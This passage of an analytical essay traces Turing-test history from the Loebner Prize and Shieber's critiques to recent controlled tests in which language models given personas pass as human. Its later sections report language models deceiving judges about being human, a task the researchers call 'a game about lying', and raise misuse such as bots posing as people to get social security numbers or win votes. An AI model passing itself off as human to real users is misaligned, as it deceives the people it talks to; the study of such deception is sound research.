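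The judges within each panel did not agree very well either. If four judges ranked the programs at random, the programs' average ranks would be at least as spread out as the adult panel's about a quarter of the time, and at least as spread out as the junior panel's about half the time.

An earlier vote gives some support to the adults' ranking. That June, twelve staff and students had chosen the finalists by voting for the most human answers to twenty questions, and their votes put the four programs in the same order as the adult panel later did. Two random orders of four programs would match one time in 24. Rosette may really have been the most convincing to adults, and the juniors' shorter conversations or different interests may explain their ranking. A larger junior panel with the same time limit as the adults could have separated these explanations.

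The selection vote was close for the last place in the final. Tutor took it with 12.30 per cent of the votes, ahead of Mitsuku, later a five-time winner, with 11.84 per cent. Twelve people with four votes each on each of twenty questions could cast at most 960 votes, so the gap was about four votes.

### A test that looks for nothing

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made an objection that more judges would not remove. They wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A program passes the imitation game when judges fail to find a difference between it and a human. From that result alone, we cannot tell whether there was no difference worth finding or the judges did not look hard enough.

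Hayes and Ford took their example from Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Sociolinguistic research had found that American women used more colour words than men. A woman might say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who knew this could look for it, and a man who wanted to win would have to learn the words. Researchers might find another difference next year. Hayes and Ford concluded that the game has no stable endpoint, because nobody can list all the differences a good judge should look for.

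Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose we use Moor's version and pass a program unless the judges do significantly better than chance, at the usual 5 per cent level. In twelve games, the program would fail only if the judges identified it at least ten times. A program that judges identify 70 per cent of the time in the long run would still pass about three such tests in four. With 100 games, it would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. An organiser could therefore help a program pass by holding fewer games.

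An organiser can meet this part of the objection by deciding beforehand how small a difference to treat as none. The organiser might require the whole 95 per cent interval for the win rate to lie between 45 and 55 per cent. That takes at least 384 games, and with fewer the interval is too wide for the program to pass.

The judges may still have asked poor questions, so organisers need controls, which are hidden parties whose identity and quality they already know. Suppose that judges unmask a simple keyword program in 95 games out of 100 and a new program in 50 out of 100. That difference of 45 percentage points is a positive finding about the new program, because the same judges, with the same time and instructions, could detect the other machine. If they unmask the keyword program in only 55 games, their 50 successes against the new program are little evidence about it. Recent experimenters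 have used ELIZA as such a control. The pairs of humans at Reading in 2008 served a related purpose.

Controls only partly answer the objection. They show that the judges can catch the control program's faults, but a new program may have other faults that nobody thought to look for. A chemist who finds no arsenic in a sample has a similar problem and deals with it by stating the smallest amount the method could have detected. Organisers can do something like this by including several control programs of increasing quality, but they have no agreed scale for measuring that quality.

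Hayes and Ford also objected that half of humanity would fail the test, since one player in every game must be judged the machine. This is true of a single game between two people, but over many games an average person would win about half, which is the standard a program has to match. Kabbach quotes Shieber as saying that failing one test "cannot be taken to be indicative of anything at all".

Hayes and Ford also complained that the test cannot measure partial progress. This is true when judges are always right, as they were in the 2011 contest. If judges sometimes err, win rates do measure progress, since a 30 per cent win rate is better than a 10 per cent one.

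Kabbach answers the worry about the judge's quality by saying that Turing wanted a whole jury, whose errors would average out. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors that all the judges share. If every judge asks only about the weather, averaging their verdicts gives a precise estimate only of how well the program talks about the weather.

### Shieber's case for a long, open test

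Shieber (2007) gave the best defence of the Turing test as evidence in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He argued that an open test of sufficient length could provide overwhelming evidence of a general ability to converse. This is consistent with his earlier criticism of the Loebner contest, which he faulted for restricting the test.

Shieber was answering the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every remark in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine would pass any one-hour test by looking up its answers, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If such a machine is possible, passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Shieber accepted this, but thought the test could still rule out such a machine in practice.

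His model was the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose that Peter claims that two large networks have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself:

1. Victoria secretly picks one of the networks at random and scrambles the labels on its points.
2. She shows Peter the result and asks which network it came from.
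3. If the structures really differ, Peter can work out the answer. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he will be right half of the time.

Peter would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty answers right by guessing. Victoria can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes by asking more questions, though she never gets a conventional proof.

Shieber applied the same reasoning to conversation. In his version, a program has a general ability to converse if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the program if it handles more than three-quarters of them. Shieber showed that the probability of passing a program without the general ability is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300 he gives 1 in 10¹⁰, a figure he had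 also used in a summary of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the formula gives an upper limit and the true probability is much smaller than either number.

This deals with lucky programs, but Aunt Bertha's machine doesn't need luck, because it stores every reply. Shieber answers that the store would have to be impossibly large. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and physics limits how much information the universe can hold. He took an estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for that limit and generously raised it to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per character, so a conversation of some 670 characters, or 140 words, has more possible versions than such a universe could store. People speak that many words in less than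 a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, it could not store every possible conversation of 800 words.

Shieber's argument is a good one against Block's machine, and he claimed no more for it. It depends on two conditions that the Loebner contests did not meet: the judge must draw on the whole range of possible conversation, and the program's author must not know in advance what the judge will say. In 1991 the programs' authors chose the topics, and even after the questions became open, Hutchens could prepare HeX from old transcripts. Real judges also do not sample conversations at random. A judge who adapts each question to the last answer might learn faster than Shieber's formula allows, as he points out, but one who sticks to small talk samples only a tiny part of the range.

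Interactive proofs also convince only the person who asks the questions. Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards has to trust that the judge chose the questions freely and kept them secret. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only what the program can handle. A public contest has to persuade people who did not ask the questions, so the organisers would need to document how the judges chose them and who could have seen them beforehand.

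Two tests run at the same time can also both give the wrong result. Shieber gives a six-line program that relays messages between two judges, so each judge would really be talking to a human. Organisers can prevent this by isolating the program, which is easy enough at a contest but harder over the internet.

The larger problem is that the proof works only if the judge can recognise a sensible reply. Programs like PC Therapist need so little storage that a limit based on the size of the universe does not rule them out. They would fail Shieber's test only because their replies make no sense, and in 1991 half of the judges accepted nonsense from Weintraub's program as whimsy.

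## An annual prize for a distant goal

Loebner set two conditions for his money. There had to be a contest every year, and every contest had to have a winner, provided that at least one program entered. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* mentions a third condition, that he had to find the rules acceptable. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) denied interfering in how the contests were run, but called himself "rabid" about holding one every year and pointed out that the committee had unanimously accepted this condition.

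Some technology prizes go to the best entry in a contest and others to the first person to reach a set goal. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, calls both kinds inducement prizes. Loebner's yearly bronze medal was the first kind and his $100,000 prize was the second. No early entrant had a realistic chance of winning the $100,000, so only the yearly prize was worth working for. Shieber thought it encouraged the wrong work.

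### The Kremer Prize

Shieber argued that a prize helps a technology only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. His example was the Kremer Prize. In 1959 Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. Kremer wanted people to build such aircraft, which by Shieber's account nobody was then doing. The task was hard, but engineers already knew enough about aerodynamics, materials and the human body to do it without a new basic discovery.

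Paul MacCready's team won in August 1977, when Bryan Allen pedalled their Gossamer Condor around the course. Shieber leaves out that Kremer had changed the terms in 1973. The prize had been open only to British designers and pilots, but after fourteen years without a winner he raised it to £50,000 and opened it to all nationalities. MacCready, an American, could not have won under the original rules. A well-chosen task was not enough to produce a winner, but Kremer could change the money and the eligibility without making the flight any easier.

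Shieber contrasts this with a prize that the Paris newspaper La Justice offered for a nonstop human-powered flight to Versailles and back. Nobody ever won it. At the time, a flight of one metre at a height of ten centimetres was enough to win another award.

Shieber thought the Loebner Prize had neither a clear purpose nor a suitable task. The application form gave the contest's purpose as furthering "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", but he could think of no scientific goal that it served better than other uses of the money would. The contest did bring publicity, but much of it was misleading. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue. Epstein said in a speech after the 1991 contest that the day had shown him how little progress the field had made in twenty-five years, but the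 six programs entered, nearly all by amateurs, were not a fair sample of the field.

The task was also far too hard, and Loebner wanted to make it harder. In *Re*, an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) recalls trying to persuade the committee to include robotics. He added the requirement for sound and pictures after its members had resigned.

Shieber's standard was whether the basic science already existed, and the committee's own limits on the topics were a sign that it did not. It is hard to judge at the time how many years a goal will take. The organisers told The Guardian in 1991 that they were confident a program would pass within ten to twenty years, and the Kremer Prize took eighteen years to win.

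### The da Vinci prize

Shieber then imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight, starting in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, and awarded every year to whoever flies highest. The first winner fixes large springs to his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so everyone hoping to win the next contest builds larger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress.

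The announcement would be wrong. Leonardo was studying anatomy and the flight of birds during those years. Such work eventually helped engineers build the Gossamer Condor, but it would not have helped anyone jump higher in 1493. Shieber thought AI was at a similar stage, with many small results that would not show up in an annual contest. When Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, Shieber added a postscript saying that bigger springs had prevailed. He was still using the comparison in 2015, when Science (2015) quoted his advice to the designers of new AI competitions.

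### Loebner's reply

Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal, with some jokes but a serious argument. He had thought of the contest in the early 1980s, while planning an AI program that he never wrote. He realised that even if the program could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He therefore wanted a permanent venue. He argued that entrants had to be able to depend on it, and to know that they were competing against one another and not against "someone's idea of the perfect program".

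Shieber had assumed that people preparing for a contest next year would have no time to study airfoils. Loebner replied that because the contest was held every year, they could do long-term work and enter when it was ready. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, since their faults would encourage other people to enter. He also defended trying to fly with springs. He suggested that a determined effort might have led people sooner to the concepts of stress and strain, and to more comfortable coaches than the one that Mozart complained had hurt his backside on the way to Vienna in 1781.

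He is right about the time, but the rewards still favour springs. At $2,000 a year, someone who won ten contests in a row with springs would collect $20,000, while someone who spent those ten years on an airfoil and won only the last contest would collect $2,000. The second entrant would need an 18 per cent chance of also winning the $100,000 to make up the difference. Few people entered for the money, but the medals and publicity also came every year.

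A prize can also be dependable without a winner every year. Kremer's offer stood for eighteen years before anyone won it, and engineers could plan around it throughout. Loebner's argument is stronger against contests that disappear, as the Winograd Schema Challenge did after its first year.

Loebner also said the contest did have a purpose. His main aim was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. Computerworld had quoted him as saying that nobody was doing anything about AI, and Shieber remarked that the several thousand members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence might be surprised to hear it. Loebner said the magazine had misquoted him and he had meant that nobody was doing anything about the Turing test. He was wrong to call the 1991 contest the first formal trial of the test, since Colby had tested PARRY twenty years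 earlier, but a regular public contest was new.

### Minsky's mock prize and Dennett's resignation

In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, noticed a clause in the contest rules under which the prize could be revoked for unauthorised use of the name "Loebner Competition". He offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke it and "spare us the horror of this obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign".

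According to Salon, Loebner thought of his answer in the bath. He would end the contest only when somebody won the gold medal, and Minsky, as an honourable man, would then have to pay the winner $100. Loebner reasoned that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, announced it in a press release, and listed him as one on the contest's website. The argument doesn't quite work, because winning a prize is not the same as getting it revoked. But Minsky had invited anyone to use the mock prize's name in advertising, which made it hard for him to object.

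In Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, Dennett recalls that he and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow wanted to add a preliminary round like the "school figures" in ice skating, the set patterns that skaters had to trace. Programs would have to do tasks such as working out what pronouns referred to or following arguments with unstated premises, and only those that did well would go on to the conversations. Dennett thought the best laboratories stayed away because the contest required "too much Disney and not enough science", and he hoped this change would persuade them to enter. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned as chairman.

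Epstein blames the committee's break-up on rule changes that Loebner wanted, while Dennett blames it on changes that Loebner rejected. Both accounts could be true. Loebner says only that the committee "resigned en masse".

Dennett's plan for a demanding preliminary round would probably have conflicted with the rule that somebody had to win every year. Every entrant in the 2016 Winograd contest still failed on pronoun problems, so such a round in 1995 could have left nobody in the final. An easier round might have changed very little. By 2018 the organisers were marking factual answers in the selection round, and Mitsuku still won.

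John Sundman, who wrote the two Salon articles, thought AI researchers disliked the prize because it drew attention to promises they had failed to keep. He predicted that a program like Wallace's, with a long list of stored replies, would pass the Turing test before anything from the best AI laboratories.

### Springs in 2019

Sundman's prediction was wrong. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber complained that entrants were still using ELIZA's tricks after two decades of contests. The 2019 winner, Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, still relied on AIML, a pattern-matching language that Wallace had created for A.L.I.C.E. The great improvement in machine conversation came from neural language models, which researchers developed outside the contest.

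Some of Loebner's other expectations came true. Only three programs entered in 1992, but Salon counts more than forty entries for 2002, so the crude winners had not put people off. Wallace told Sundman that the annual prize "certainly motivated me". He and Worswick worked on their programs for years, and AIML, which Wallace gave away, was the kind of useful by-product Loebner had hoped for. Entrants had time for long-term work, as Loebner had said they would, but the winners used it to improve techniques that did not bring the distant goal closer.

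Shieber was right that the advance would come from elsewhere and would not appear as steady improvement in an annual contest. He was less accurate about the kind of work that would produce it, since he expected basic research on intelligent behaviour, which he contrasted with engineering. Language models owe a great deal to engineering, especially to larger networks, more text and more computing power, and a critic in the 1990s could easily have mistaken an early one for a piece of engineering that would lead nowhere.

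### Mitsuku and Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) compares Mitsuku with one of these newer systems, Google's Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meena's developers trained it on public social media conversations and devised a way to score conversation. People judged whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense after almost any good news, for example, but it isn't specific. The score is the average of two percentages, the share of replies judged to make sense and the share judged specific.

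| Party | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | — | — | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | — | — | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |

Mitsuku scored 30 points lower than the humans and 23 points lower than the full version of Meena. This method gives no credit for whimsical nonsense and only half credit for a stock reply that happens to make sense. Mitsuku was 25 points behind the humans on sense and 35 behind on specificity, roughly what one would expect from a program with many stored remarks.

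The developers tested their own program with their own measure, and they used the web version of Mitsuku, not the contest entry. The measure also doesn't assess truth, so a false reply can get full marks. But these problems are unlikely to explain all 23 points, and the result fits what language models later did.

The Loebner Prize could have reflected this change only if somebody had entered a program like Meena. Even then, it would have shown only that the new program beat the others, because a ranking has no fixed scale. If every entrant had become twice as good between 2018 and 2019, Mitsuku could have won in the same way.

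Shieber later made a fixed standard one of his five principles for AI prizes. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduced his article as part of a search for new tests. As Cohn summarises the other four principles in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, organisers should give the award only when someone deserves it, follow the spirit of the rules, let the public inspect the results, and choose a goal that is difficult but possible. In 2016 Shieber still thought the full Turing test was too hard, and he saw no way to design a general AI prize that met all five principles in the short term. The Loebner Prize ended three years later, when its task was coming within reach.

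### An award for discoveries

In 1994 Shieber proposed that Loebner stop testing programs and instead fund an occasional award modeled on the Nobel prizes. It would go to a discovery that brought Turing's goal closer, even if it would not help a program in a present-day contest. Specialists would check the results and nominate candidates, and eminent people from a wider range of fields would choose among them. Nobody would win if no work was good enough.

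The Leibniz award for automatic theorem proving, which the Fredkin Foundation endowed in 1983, already worked in a similar way. It promised $100,000 for the first major new theorem whose proof depended on contributions from a computer. A committee of mathematicians would decide whether a theorem qualified. In the meantime, researchers could win smaller awards for earlier foundational work or for promising current work.

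An award of this kind could have rewarded Leonardo's studies of birds, which would have won nothing under the da Vinci prize. But the committee would have had to recognise their importance centuries before anyone flew. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) explains that the sponsor of a goal-based prize does not need to know who is likely to succeed or which method is best, and pays only if somebody succeeds. Shieber wanted people from other fields on his committee so that it would not simply follow the conventional wisdom in AI. Even so, it might well have overlooked early work on predicting the next word.

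An expert award also gives researchers less direction. A commenter on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* doubts that recognition prizes can do more than encourage work in a field generally, whereas Kremer's entrants knew exactly what they had to build. Amateurs would lose the most, because Wallace and Worswick could enter Loebner's contest without persuading any expert that their ideas were original, and Shieber's committee would probably never have considered them.

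Loebner did not take up the proposal. He replied that he had no patent on prizes and that he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize".

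## Controlled Turing tests of language models

Loebner panels were too small to measure much, and the organisers changed the format too often for anyone to compare one year with another. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, avoided both problems in two experiments that they first reported in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a third experiment with longer games.

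### How the games worked

Each judge typed to a human and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The judge then chose which one was the human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight games in random order, four as judge and four as the human being judged. No judge met the same program twice. The two experiments produced 1,023 usable games. A typical game had about eight messages in four minutes.

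Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they could not choose a definition of passing after seeing the results.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and used ELIZA as a control. The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. A longer prompt added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. They then collected new games, so any luck the prompt had in the earlier study did not inflate its results.

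The table gives the win rates. The intervals for the combined results use the same method as those given earlier for the Loebner winners.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67% to 78% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50% to 62% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30% to 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28% to 44% |
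| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% to 31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15% to 30% |

Judges in both groups usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were not just guessing. They could not reliably pick the human over either model with a persona, and they did much worse than chance against GPT-4.5.

A judge who picks GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time is, in a sense, telling the two apart, since reversing every verdict would make the judge right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a program only has to seem more human than most of them. Only the programs were told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and Jones and Bergen add that the confederates might have matched GPT-4.5 with the same instruction.

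### Why the ranking does not follow capability

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored about the same as GPT-4o, which can write software and translate between languages. GPT-4o was about 0.9 times as likely to win as ELIZA was, so if you knew only that one of them had won a game, you would have almost no idea which it was. These real pass rates are even less useful for telling the programs apart than the invented rates of 60 and 40 per cent used earlier.

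The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 per cent. GPT-4o would presumably have gained from a persona as well. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier study in which judges thought GPT-4o with a persona was human 77 per cent of the time, though those judges spoke to only one party at a time, which makes the test easier to pass.

One person who chose ELIZA as the human explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". By 2025 people expected a chatbot to be polite and helpful, so a program that was neither could seem human. Hutchens had also used rudeness to make his program seem human in 1996, when judges knew far less about chatbots.

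Jones and Bergen defend giving the models a persona. They argue that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions from somebody, and that a language model with no prompt would fail because it would say it was an AI. This is a good reply to anyone who says the models did not really pass, but it does not make the win rate a measure of capability, because a contest on these terms would also reward whoever wrote the best prompt.

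Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but cannot by themselves make it succeed, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it faces. But if judges go by slang and typing errors, a model can win by imitating those. ELIZA's score is better evidence that GPT-4.5 needed more than tricks, because ELIZA also plays a character and judges still picked it as the machine in three games out of four. Keeping up a persona while a stranger asks whatever they like takes considerable skill with language. GPT-4o had that skill too, but it didn't help without the right prompt.

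The mismatch extends beyond these six programs. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) compared 26 AI systems with people on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and holding conversations. A system's ability to imitate people correlated only minimally with its scores on standard performance measures.

Turing might not have minded that a machine as capable as GPT-4o failed, since he never treated failure as showing a lack of intelligence. Unlike a prize contest, his argument didn't require the game to rank machines.

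### What the judges asked and noticed

In 61 per cent of games the judge made small talk, about the other party's day or job, for example. In half of them the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind in Turing's specimen dialogue. (A game could fall into several categories.)

Judges were most often right when they typed something strange or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, though few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, because language models learn from vast amounts of writing about both and can easily produce more. This does not prove that the unusual questions caused the better results, since skilled judges may have been more likely to ask them. The undergraduates, for instance, asked more logic and mathematics questions than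 the Prolific judges, but were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question.

When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. Some said they could "just tell". Judges were most accurate when they cited how directly the other party handled questions, or said that it did not know something any AI would know. Being suspicious of too much knowledge helped judges in 2025, although it had misled Cynthia Clay's judges in 1991.

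Letting judges ask questions still matters a great deal to how well they identify AI systems. Zhang and colleagues asked people to label the parties in finished conversations, and these readers identified the AI systems only 47 per cent of the time. In a separate live test, judges put their own questions to a human and to GPT-3.5 and identified both correctly every time. The difference is very large, although GPT-3.5 is now old and the two tests differed in other ways.

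### Longer games

Five minutes leaves little time to follow up a suspicion. In the third experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 fifteen-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent.

Both models passed again, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa had won 65 per cent of the short games and ELIZA 27 per cent. Each scored about ten percentage points lower in the long games, though either drop could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this isn't evidence that the extra time mattered, because the model changed as well.

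### Differences that judges miss

Hayes and Ford worried that a machine might pass only because judges overlooked the differences between it and a person. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check for this, at least in short written answers.

People and language models answered questions about brief stories involving irony, deception and the like. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to identify either the human's or the AI's. The researchers also gave a simple statistical model features of each answer, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent.

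On a scale where 0 is guessing, the human judges' ability to pick out the human's answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs, so the text still contained plenty of evidence that people were not using. These were answers to a psychology test, and a persona that made typing errors would remove some of the clues. Even so, a pass with human judges is weak evidence that a model writes as people do.

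### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen's players all took the test in English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish, in Finland. They expected the model to fail because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as judge and confederate at the same time. A judge sent the same question to another player and to ChatGPT 5.2, compared the replies, and did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

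Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed under the preregistered rule, which required that the judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance.

With so few games, the rule was easy to satisfy. The 33 definite verdicts are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent. If every judge had reached a decision, 24 of the 36 would have had to be right for the model to fail. Judges who were right 65 per cent of the time in the long run would fall short of that in about half of such experiments. There was also no weak program like ELIZA to show what these judges could detect. The study is good evidence that Finnish did not make the model easy to spot, but it cannot show that judges do no better than chance. (Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would succeed, so the small sample did their own hypothesis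 no favours.)

The analysis of the judges' reasons is more convincing. In 23 rounds, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The judge was right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The judges noticed a difference between the replies, but they assumed that a language model could not write slang, when the model had usually written it.

Segersven and Henttonen also tried a new way of producing the prompt, which was to describe the experiment to the model and ask it to write one. The resulting prompt described a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and never uses lists. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's reply. That may have helped the model considerably, since length was the best clue for identifying GPT-4's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

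UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models he tested could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can figure out much of this when asked.

### Standing in for a person

Even if the win rate does not measure capability, it may measure what Jones and Bergen call substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models the test is "a game about lying". He and Bergen also describe it as a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive, since a model wins by convincing somebody that it is human.

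For this purpose the score with the persona is the one that matters, because somebody who wants a program to pose as a person will write the best prompt they can. The effect of the persona is therefore no longer a fault in the test. Bergen mentions people who want to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. Jones and Bergen also worry that machines could displace friendships and devalue ordinary conversation. They call machines that pass as human "counterfeit people", a phrase they borrow from Daniel Dennett.

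Familiarity with the technology seems to help judges little. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted a judge's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but no better at identifying the human's.

The win rates probably understate how easily a model could deceive people who are not looking for a machine. But they may overstate how easily it could pass as someone the judge knows, because the judges and confederates were strangers. A friend could ask about a shared memory, and even the undergraduates, who shared only a campus, did better than the Prolific judges.

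Jones and Bergen also suggest that models could take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. The test shows that a customer might not notice the change, but it doesn't show that a model could do the work, because nobody in these games had a problem that the model needed to solve.

### Whether a pass shows intelligence

Some academics do take the result as evidence of intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is the first piece of evidence they mention.

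Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, explains that it sorts evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next requires achievements such as gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. According to the article, the best models have reached the first two.

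Their case would lose very little without the Turing test. Olympiad problems have correct answers, so a model can't earn marks for a wrong answer by adopting a persona. The 73 per cent win rate is evidence against the idea that GPT-4.5 is just a better ELIZA, since ELIZA's rate was far lower under the same conditions. But the win rate is not a good measure of intelligence, because it fell by half when the same model was tested without its persona.

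*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a reply in Nature, argues that success on behavioural tests cannot establish general intelligence because such tests may reward pattern matching. This objection also applies to olympiad problems, so it is not specific to the imitation game.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are only various tests like it. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and suggests that a model may pass the first kind of test but fail the second. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly held friendly conversations. An expert given several hours might still identify the same models as machines, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, specialist judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback.

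### Imitation games between machines

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, drop the requirement that the machine imitate a human. In their version, any program can be the target, and the target is also the judge. Suppose that the target is Claude. A copy of Claude talks to a hidden party, which is either another copy of Claude or a different model, such as Gemini, with instructions to imitate Claude. Each is equally likely. For an imitator *A* and a target *B*, *A* passes if

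Pr(*B* identifies the hidden party correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is a small margin that the experimenters choose. They then write *A* ≥ *B*. The idea is that a program able to do everything *B* does should be able to pass for *B*.

Nine models played 2,160 games. A model's fooling score is how often it deceived the others, and its judging score is how often it was right as judge. The last column gives each model's rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks.

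| Model | Fooling | Judging | Average | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8 |
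| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 9 |

The average score puts the models in nearly the same order as the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The correlation is only 0.73 for fooling scores alone and 0.78 for judging scores alone. Much of the agreement therefore comes from testing each model in both roles, which the Loebner Prize never did. The nine models also range from small ones to some of the best of early 2026, and almost any reasonable test would separate those extremes.

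The machine judges asked more searching questions than the human ones. They asked about science, logic, facts or the like in about 63 per cent of the classifiable games. But they asked about style or identity in 89 per cent, and relied on substantive questions without asking about style or identity in only 7 per cent. When the researchers banned questions about style, most of the results they rechecked stayed about the same, though some changed, especially with Claude Opus as judge. Extra turns helped the good judges. Claude Opus identified Gemini's imitation 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent after three or more.

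The comparisons are not always transitive, meaning that *A* can pass for *B* and *B* for *C* without *A* passing for *C*. With ε set to zero, transitivity held in just under 60 per cent of cases. Loebner was worried about the same inconsistency in human judges when he gave up numerical ratings in 2004.

A program can also be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to its capability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a program that asks for a password stored in its own settings. Every copy of the program has the password, but even a far more capable imitator would lack it and be exposed. They propose letting the imitator question a copy of the target before the game begins, which defeats the password only if the copy reveals it. Developers competing for a prize would have good reason to build in a password that the copy would not reveal.

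## Leaderboards decided by public votes

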